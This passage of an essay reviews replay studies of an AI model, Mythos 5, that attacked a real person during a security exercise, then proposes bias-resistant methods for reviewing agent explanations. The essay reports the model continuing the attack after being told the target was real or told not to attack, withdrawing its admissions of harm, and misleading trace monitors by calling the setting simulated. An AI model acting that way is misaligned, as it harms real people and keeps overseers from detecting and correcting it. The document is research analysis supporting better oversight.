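Järviniemi and colleagues describe no step that kept human reviewers from knowing that the maintainer was real. In one check, however, their instructions to an AI grader, Claude Opus 5, did not reveal whether the maintainer belonged to the exercise. In 25 reruns of the incident, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on. To check whether it had learned something that justified this, the researchers gave Opus 5 the results of the model's commands without its reasoning. Opus 5 found that the new evidence pointed away from a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 reruns, pointed neither way in six and supported a connection in one.

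The list of invalid justifications was less protected against bias. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and they treat this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the researchers knew the maintainer was real, so belief bias may have kept them from noticing bad arguments for that conclusion.

Mythos 5 also gave more invalid justifications than the other models. This difference is harder to attribute to hindsight because the researchers judged all the models against the same list. But a model that correctly answered that the maintainer was real had little reason to argue the opposite, so the count partly measures how often each model answered incorrectly.

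The two organizations discussed their findings with each other and both knew the outcome, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

### Changing what the model knew

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying part of the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before an important step in the attack, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

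They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another model imitated the computer's responses without an internet connection. Separately, they asked the first model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But in every replay, even those with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

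This is strong evidence against the excuse that the model didn't know. Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident are slightly more consistent with the excuse that the model thought the internet was simulated. Adding signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to state that it was real, but did not significantly change its actions. Telling the model in a single line that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays.

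Anthropic also found that the model tended to continue what it was already doing. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when a reminder of the exercise's limits came immediately before, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Aviation investigators recognize a similar pattern in pilots who continue an approach as the weather gets worse. Local rationality is useful here because the tendency to continue explains the behavior better than the model's stated reasons do, and developers can address that tendency.

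### What a rate adds to a single outcome

Replays also show how typical an outcome was. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model was attacking a real company when it recognized the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. Someone who read only this trace might credit the model with good judgment. When Anthropic replayed the incident from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

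That figure is not enough to estimate how long the attack would usually have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But if a model that ignores the company's name once tends to keep ignoring it, the attack could go on much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

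A rate from a small number of runs is also uncertain. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 original runs, or 21 percent. One common way to calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for a share *p* of *n* runs is the Wilson formula, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *p* = 0.209 and *n* = 43, this gives (0.254 ± 0.130) ÷ 1.089, so the model could have been going out of bounds in anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent of runs. With the same share in 430 runs, the interval would narrow to about 17 to 25 percent.

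The interval accounts only for chance variation in this exercise, with internet access on and safeguards off. It also gives all nine runs equal weight, although they differed in severity. If the most serious case was the only one of its kind, its rate was 1 in 43, and the same formula gives an interval from about 0.4 to 12 percent.

The replays in which Mythos 5 always continued are consistent with the 21 percent, because they began when it was already attacking. Suppose the hospital's agent picks out an old "tmp" folder in 20 percent of cleanups. If it deletes the folder unopened in 95 percent of replays from that point, the chance that a whole cleanup includes such a deletion is 0.20 × 0.95, or 19 percent. A reviewer who quoted only the 95 percent would overstate that chance fivefold.

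Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, while the other six models did so in 8 percent or fewer, so the incident was not a freak event. But every scenario began after failed attempts at the exercise, when a model may be more likely to go out of bounds, so the 60 percent is not an estimate of the rate in the original test either.

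### How a reconstruction can mislead

A model may detect that a reconstructed setting is fake. In 89 percent of runs in the invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tools' results as fabricated. If a model correctly infers that nobody real can be harmed, it may attack more readily than in real use, and the replays will overestimate the danger.

A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In the invented scenarios, Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had become better at recognizing the test. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2 percent of runs, so its results are less likely to have been affected by it.

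Hindsight can affect the reconstruction. Investigators choose where to start a replay because they know which step turned out to matter, much as whoever prepares a malpractice file knows which decisions to include. They also decide which details to correct. The institute's researchers had good reason to remove the word "personas", but the original model had been working from a summary that contained it. A timeline of the information available to the model has to follow its summary at each point, because it may no longer have had access to evidence from earlier in the transcript.

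That gap provides only a partial excuse. The model had produced the misleading summary itself, and its attacks continued after the researchers corrected it.

### Excusing a model too readily

Dekker's question works best when the person answering it tries to tell the truth. People forget things and protect themselves, but investigators can compare their accounts with recordings and promise not to punish them. A model's traces can leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with hints showed, and Mythos 5's traces also contained what seem to be justifications for a decision it had already made.

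In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, the model's account changed depending on when it was asked. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88 percent of answers. Much later in the attack, it almost never did, though it had seen many more signs that the systems were real. When it admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7 percent of the time.

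The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. This modest increase looks a little like the candor that blameless reviews are meant to encourage, but most of the private answers still didn't acknowledge the harm.

The substitution test can also be too forgiving. Six of seven models frequently attacked in the replays, so by Reason's argument the situation was largely at fault. When the test is applied to people, this conclusion keeps an organization from punishing someone for a mistake that most colleagues would have made. But models that learned in similar ways may share a flaw, and a flaw shared by many models is more dangerous than a flaw in only one.

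The situation did contribute. The Record quotes the institute as saying that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the behavior to some degree. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a lack of monitoring as the failure common to this and similar incidents. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, started monitoring its tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them. These changes don't correct the model's reasoning, which could cause the same trouble somewhere with weaker controls.

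Accepting a model's excuse can also leave an attack undetected. Anthropic found that new monitors that read traces after the fact would have missed its Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Such claims sometimes appear in ordinary use too, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate of 0.76 percent for one model's internal traffic. They recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the trace describes the setting as a simulation.

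Suppose the hospital's agent had written that the server was probably a test copy. Reviewers should find out what evidence the agent had seen that this was a test copy and not the real server before they accept its claim as a reason for the deletion. If it had seen none, its claim doesn't justify the deletion, even if the server later turns out to have been a test copy.

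## How to test for the bias and review explanations with less of it

The experiment and review procedure described here are proposals. The experiment would give people the same AI explanation and vary only what they learn about the outcome. The review procedure is adapted from forensic science, where some laboratories already use a similar one.

### The proposed experiment

Each rater would read a trace from the hospital's agent and a complete log of its commands. A random third of the raters would then learn that the folder had held the only copy of some patient records. Another third would learn that nobody needed anything in it, and the rest would learn nothing about the outcome.

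Half of each group would read a sound trace and half a flawed one. In the sound trace, the agent opens a sample of the files and finds only old logs, checks that nobody has used the folder for two years, and sees that the backup system reports a complete copy from the night before. In the flawed trace, the agent relies on the folder's name and date. Both traces can end in a loss, even the sound one, because the sample may miss the records and the backup may have failed without warning.

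The design resembles that of the study by van Sassen and colleagues, in which the cases differed only in how they ended. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a similar experiment with faces. Participants saw three possible matches for a criminal, which the researchers had randomly paired with background information. The person who was said to have committed similar crimes looked more like the criminal to participants.

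Raters should see only one ending for each trace, because outcome effects shrink when people compare two endings side by side. The group that isn't told the outcome should still read a closing sentence of the same length, perhaps about what time the log ended, since extra text can affect judgments even if it has no relevant content. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge answers to questions about images in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Adding an empty, generic explanation made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer.

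The researchers also need to determine which traces are sound without relying on the ending. They could replay the agent on many test folders and measure how often each way of deciding leads it to destroy something important. A panel of system administrators could then check the traces without learning the endings, so that outcome bias doesn't affect which traces they count as sound.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a firearms test with a questionable answer key. Examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a reference bullet. None did, but for three of the bullets almost half of the responses were "inconclusive", and the test provider accepted this as correct because it was the most common response. The fourth bullet was too easy to reveal much about differences in skill, since 98 percent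 of examiners got it right. The flaws in the traces should therefore range from obvious to subtle.

Some of the examiners had also assumed that at least one bullet must match. Raters may similarly assume that a trace is in the study because something went wrong. The researchers should ask the no-outcome group afterward what they think happened, since a rater who guessed there was a loss was not really blind.

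### What to ask the raters

Raters would answer four questions, using a scale from 1 to 10 for all but the last:

- Plausibility: how convincing is this explanation?
- Faithfulness: how accurately does it report what led the agent to delete the folder?
- Soundness: how good was the reasoning, given what the agent knew or could easily have checked?
- Probability of harm: out of 100 deletions that looked like this one beforehand, how many would destroy something important?

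Testing judgments of faithfulness requires a separate set of traces, because reasoning can be sound even if it didn't cause the action. The researchers could add a note to the agent's instructions telling it to delete the largest folders first, then replay the run with and without the note to confirm that the note caused the deletion. A trace that mentioned only the folder's name and date would then be unfaithful. Raters should see the replay results, since Jacovi and Goldberg may be right that people cannot judge faithfulness from the text alone.

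Payment for the probability question should reward honest answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends *proper scoring rules*, which are formulas that give people the highest expected payment for reporting what they believe. One such rule pays 1 − (*p* − *s*)² dollars for an answer of *p*, where *s* would be 1 if another folder, drawn at random from the test set, held something important and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the chance is 10 percent expects to earn 91 cents for answering 10 percent and 87 cents for answering 30 percent. Because the payment depends on a different folder, raters gain nothing by exaggerating the risk to justify their anger about this folder.

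For each rating scale, the researchers would then calculate:

outcome effect = mean rating after a benign ending − mean rating after a harmful ending

Suppose the average soundness rating is 6.4 after a benign ending, 6.1 with no ending and 5.2 after a harmful one. The outcome effect is 1.2 points, the difference between the benign and harmful endings. Compared with no ending, the harmful ending lowers the rating by 0.9 points and the benign ending raises it by 0.3. The no-outcome ratings also indicate how blind reviewers would have rated the trace, which a hospital needs to know before it pays for blind review.

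The other ratings help explain the effect. If soundness ratings fall after harm and the estimated probability rises, hindsight bias may be responsible. If they fall but the probability stays the same, outcome bias is more likely. A fall in plausibility alone is not necessarily an error, but a fall in faithfulness would be, because the raters already have the log and the replay results.

In the basic design, the harmful ending also shows that the agent was wrong about the folder. To separate the effects of error and harm, another group could learn that the folder held patient records but that the hospital restored them from the backup within minutes. Comparing this group with the benign group would show the effect of the agent being wrong, and comparing it with the harmful group would show the effect of harm.

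The researchers could also repeat the experiment and tell all raters that chance decided the ending, so that they don't treat it as evidence about the agent. To make this true, the researchers could prepare two copies of the server, one with patient records among the files that the agent never opens, and toss a coin to choose between them. But telling raters this might reveal the purpose of the study, so the first run should leave it out.

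Lay raters are easier to recruit than incident reviewers, but they may react differently. Research cited in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* suggests that seniority weakens outcome bias, so the sample should include experienced reviewers.

### A harsher standard or a lost ability

If ratings fall after harm, the raters may be demanding more of every explanation, or they may have become worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, can distinguish between these possibilities.

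The analysis needs a yes-or-no decision, so each rater would also accept or reject the trace's reasoning. Write *H* for the share of flawed traces that raters reject and *F* for the share of sound traces that they reject. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Cai and colleagues use these two formulas:

- *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
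- *c* = ½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first, *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well raters tell flawed traces from sound ones, and is 0 if they reject both equally often. The second, the *criterion* (*c*), measures how strict they are. A higher *c* means they reject more readily. The table compares two invented results for the harmful ending with one for raters who learned no outcome.

| Group | Flawed traces rejected (*H*) | Sound traces rejected (*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
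|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Harmful, harsher standard | 85% | 37% | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| Harmful, lost ability | 54% | 34% | 0.51 | −0.16 |

For the no-outcome group, *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, so *d*′ is about 1.37 and *c* is about −0.16. In both harmful results, raters reject many more of the sound traces, 37 and 34 percent instead of 20. Researchers who used only sound traces could hardly tell the two results apart. They also need flawed traces, because stricter raters reject more of those and confused raters reject fewer.

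The two problems also need different remedies. If knowing about the harm makes reviewers stricter but they still rank traces correctly, the hospital could compare the disputed trace with others they rated just as strictly. If the reviewers can no longer tell good reasoning from bad, the hospital should discard their ratings and find reviewers who do not know the outcome.

The study by Cai and colleagues shows that overall accuracy can hide a large change in leniency. Without an explanation, their AI judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers and 23.3 percent of correct ones. With a plausible explanation attached, they rejected 29.7 and 12.6 percent. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a *d*′ of 0.54 without the explanation and 0.61 with it, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges had mainly become more lenient. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage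 points because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

That experiment tested how explanations affect AI models' judgments of answers, so we can't use it to predict how outcomes affect people's judgments of explanations. The closest evidence from people is the meta-analysis of logic puzzles by Trippas and colleagues, which also found mostly a change in the standard applied.

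If a rater rejects every flawed trace, *z*(*H*) is infinite, so researchers need many traces per rater or a statistical model that pools raters. The formulas also assume that impressions of sound and flawed traces vary equally. Confidence ratings can help check this, and Scurich and Albright recommend collecting them for every forensic judgment. Raters will also need practice. González and colleagues found that people became better at predicting a model's answers after about 15 examples, and excluded each participant's first 15 from the main analysis.

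### How many raters

The number of raters depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For *d* = 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 raters per group. The three groups would need 525 raters in total.

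An effect of 0.3 is a cautious target. The replication of Baron and Hershey found 1.10 for physicians' decisions, but Hase and Bansal found differences of only about 0.17 and 0.27 between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 raters per group.

The researchers will also want to know whether the outcome affects ratings of sound and flawed traces differently. Suppose that harm lowers ratings of sound traces by 0.45 standard deviations and ratings of flawed ones by 0.15. The average effect is 0.3, and the difference between the effects, called the *interaction*, is also 0.3. But detecting the interaction takes four times as many raters as detecting the average effect, or about 700 per group. This is because each of the two effects is estimated from only half the raters, and subtracting one from the other combines their random errors.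 An interaction of 0.15 would take about 2,800 raters per group.

Having each person rate both a sound and a flawed trace reduces the number of raters needed, since a generally harsh rater will mark both down and the harshness cancels out. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, about 175 raters per group are enough to detect an interaction of 0.3. However, the contrast between the traces may make the flaw easier to see.

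Including a no-outcome group also means recruiting more raters. If harm lowers ratings by 0.15 and a benign ending raises them by 0.15, detecting the total effect of 0.30 takes 175 raters per group, but detecting each part separately takes about 700 per group. Because many comparisons are possible, the researchers should announce one main test in advance, such as the outcome effect on soundness. They should also use many traces, because a result from one trace may not apply to others, no matter how many people rate it.

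### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners also need information that can bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. But after seeing it, the examiner may start to find its features in a smudge.

This contributed to an error after the Madrid train bombings. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) recounts that senior FBI examiners concluded with "100%" certainty that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. They had looked at the two prints together without first analyzing each one alone. The examiners who verified the match already knew their colleague's conclusion. An official review found that the side-by-side method had probably encouraged circular reasoning. According to *Biased and Biasing*,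 the FBI laboratory later focused on a more linear approach, partly in response to that finding.

*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) proposed reducing bias in DNA analysis by having examiners analyze the crime-scene sample and record their findings before they see the suspect's profile. They may revise their analysis afterward if they document the changes.

In *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) argued that this left too much freedom, because documenting a biased change makes the bias easier to see but does not remove it. In their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, examiners also record how confident they are before they see the suspect's sample. The laboratory can then limit later changes, for example by capping their number or by letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. If an examiner wants to change a confident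 judgment, the laboratory can require a blind review by a colleague or forbid the change.

An expanded version covers other kinds of information. Quigley-McBride and colleagues provide a worksheet for rating how biasing, subjective and irrelevant each item is. The crime-scene sample itself normally gets the lowest score for bias and irrelevance, while another examiner's verdict gets 4 for bias and 5 for irrelevance. Examiners start with the least biasing and most relevant material, and may never see the rest.

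### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the problem is much better than the evidence for this remedy. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list experiments in which irrelevant information affected judgments of fingerprints, DNA, bloodstains and other evidence. But in 2022 they wrote that the discussion of linear sequential unmasking had so far been conceptual, and that laboratories had been left to work out how to use it.

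The recording step is workable. In the test described in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners marked up the crime-scene print and judged its value before they saw the comparison print. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, studied how examiners changed such markings afterward. Dror and colleagues point out that one wrong identification in this research involved substantial changes to the original markings. A record of changes can therefore show where to look for an error, but we can't tell from a single case how often it would.

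*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study of second opinions in firearms cases, reports that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If examiners who knew it disagreed 5 percent of the time, for example, blind examiners would disagree about 21 percent of the time. As Scurich and Albright note, these were real cases in which nobody knew the true answer, so the study shows that blind examiners are more independent, but not that they are more accurate. It also tested the effect of hiding a colleague's opinion, not of revealing evidence in stages.

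Some other evidence is less encouraging. Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, concludes that the effects of blinding and redaction can't be measured without more research using expert examiners and a wider range of material. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* reports that a South Australian forensic laboratory's assessment of its own risk from bias put the limited benefit of some measures in context. However, document examiners at Costa Rica's national forensic laboratory have implemented linear sequential unmasking, and the US Department of Justice describes their work as a foundation for using it more widely.

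Reviewers may also resist blind review. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* surveyed 403 experienced forensic examiners in 21 countries, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Most believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower, although telling people to ignore an outcome does little to reduce the bias.

### A staged review

The hospital could adapt sequential unmasking to review its agent's deletion. Nobody has tested this procedure on AI incidents, so the hospital should treat it as a trial.

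1. **Cut the trace.** Someone who will not rate it ends the trace just before the deletion command runs, using a rule written before the incident. Forensic laboratories sometimes give this job to a case manager. At the laboratory described in *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, case managers act as a buffer between the people who request tests and the analysts.
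2. **Mix in matched benign cases.** The case manager adds traces of 19 harmless deletions from similar servers, cut by the same rule, and puts all 20 in random order. Reviewers do not learn how many ended badly.
3. **Record a rating.** For each trace, reviewers rate the soundness of the reasoning, estimate the probability of harm, state their confidence and give their reasons. The software then locks the answers, as González and colleagues did before showing participants a model's prediction.
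4. **Reveal the outcome in stages.** Reviewers first learn what the folder held, which may contradict something in the trace. They rate again, and only then learn how much harm followed, because the severity is more upsetting and tells them less about the reasoning.
5. **Record any change with its reason.** Reviewers may give a new rating, but the first one stays in the report. A change from a confident first rating goes to a second reviewer who knows neither the outcome nor the first reviewer's opinion.

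A good reason to doubt the trace is something the outcome revealed about what the agent did or saw. For example, the agent may have written that it found only log files when the folder contained none. "It should have been more careful with patient records" is not a good reason if nothing the agent could easily have checked suggested that the folder held patient records.

Reviewers should also learn the outcomes of the harmless deletions and have the same chance to change those ratings. If their ratings fall by 1.5 points on average after losses and rise by 0.2 after harmless outcomes, the hospital has a rough measure of how much knowing the outcome changes its reviewers' ratings. The hospital would need to combine many reviews, since one incident provides only one loss.

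To check whether the blinding worked, the hospital can also ask reviewers, before the reveal, which trace they think caused the incident. A reviewer who guesses at random has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If 12 reviewers guess independently, three or more would pick the right trace by luck only about 2 percent of the time, so three or more correct guesses would suggest that something in the file revealed the answer.

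Mixing cases could change the reviewers' standard without making them more accurate. Forensic examiners sometimes use an *evidence lineup*, in which they compare a crime-scene sample with several people's samples instead of only the suspect's. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, this makes their responses more conservative. Reviewers who read 20 similar traces might become more lenient because careless reasoning starts to look normal. Adding a few traces of known quality would let the hospital calculate *d*′ and *c* for its reviewers and see whether mixing changed their accuracy, their standard, or both.

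### What it costs

If a trace takes 15 minutes to review, three reviewers need 45 minutes in total to review the disputed trace alone and 15 hours to review it along with 19 benign ones. The case manager also has to find, match and cut the benign traces. Using four benign traces instead of 19 reduces the reviewers' total time to under four hours, but each reviewer then has a 1 in 5 chance of guessing which deletion caused the loss, up from 1 in 20.

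Some of this time is useful in itself, because reviewers may learn from the benign traces that the agent regularly deletes folders without opening them. The hospital would want to know that even if the disputed trace turned out to be sound. For minor incidents, the full procedure probably takes too much time. The hospital could then skip the matched cases and have one colleague rate the cut trace before anyone tells them what happened.

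### Where it fails

Reviewers can sometimes guess the outcome from the trace itself, as when the agent wrote "this folder contains patient records, but I need the space" before deleting the folder. The case manager has to leave that sentence in because it is the best evidence of bad reasoning. Explanations written after the loss are even harder to separate from the outcome, because an apology discloses it and may be what is under review. Attributions are usually easier to separate, since a highlight on "tmp" and the date contains only information that the agent had before it acted.

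Long incidents may have no obvious place to cut the trace. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model took many steps against a real person and should have considered the results along the way. Reviewers could rate such a trace in segments, locking each rating before seeing the next segment. This would stop the final outcome from affecting the early ratings, but by the middle of the attack reviewers would probably know where it was heading.

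The response to an urgent incident cannot wait for a blind review. If the agent is still deleting folders, the hospital has to stop it and recover the data, and the people doing this need to know everything. The hospital can still save the full log and keep a few reviewers out of the response so they don't learn the outcome. It has to choose them quickly, because all the staff may hear about the missing records within hours. If the incident is widely reported, the hospital may have to find reviewers from outside or record that they already knew the outcome when they gave their first view of the case.

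The procedure can also do harm if the hospital treats the first rating as correct whenever the two differ. In the earlier calculation, where reviewers had the agent's text but no log of its commands, a fair rating fell from 7.0 to 5.2 after a loss. A rule against changing confident ratings would have prevented that correction. Reviewers with an incomplete record should be free to revise their ratings, and the hospital should use the later rating if the stated reason for the change is sound.
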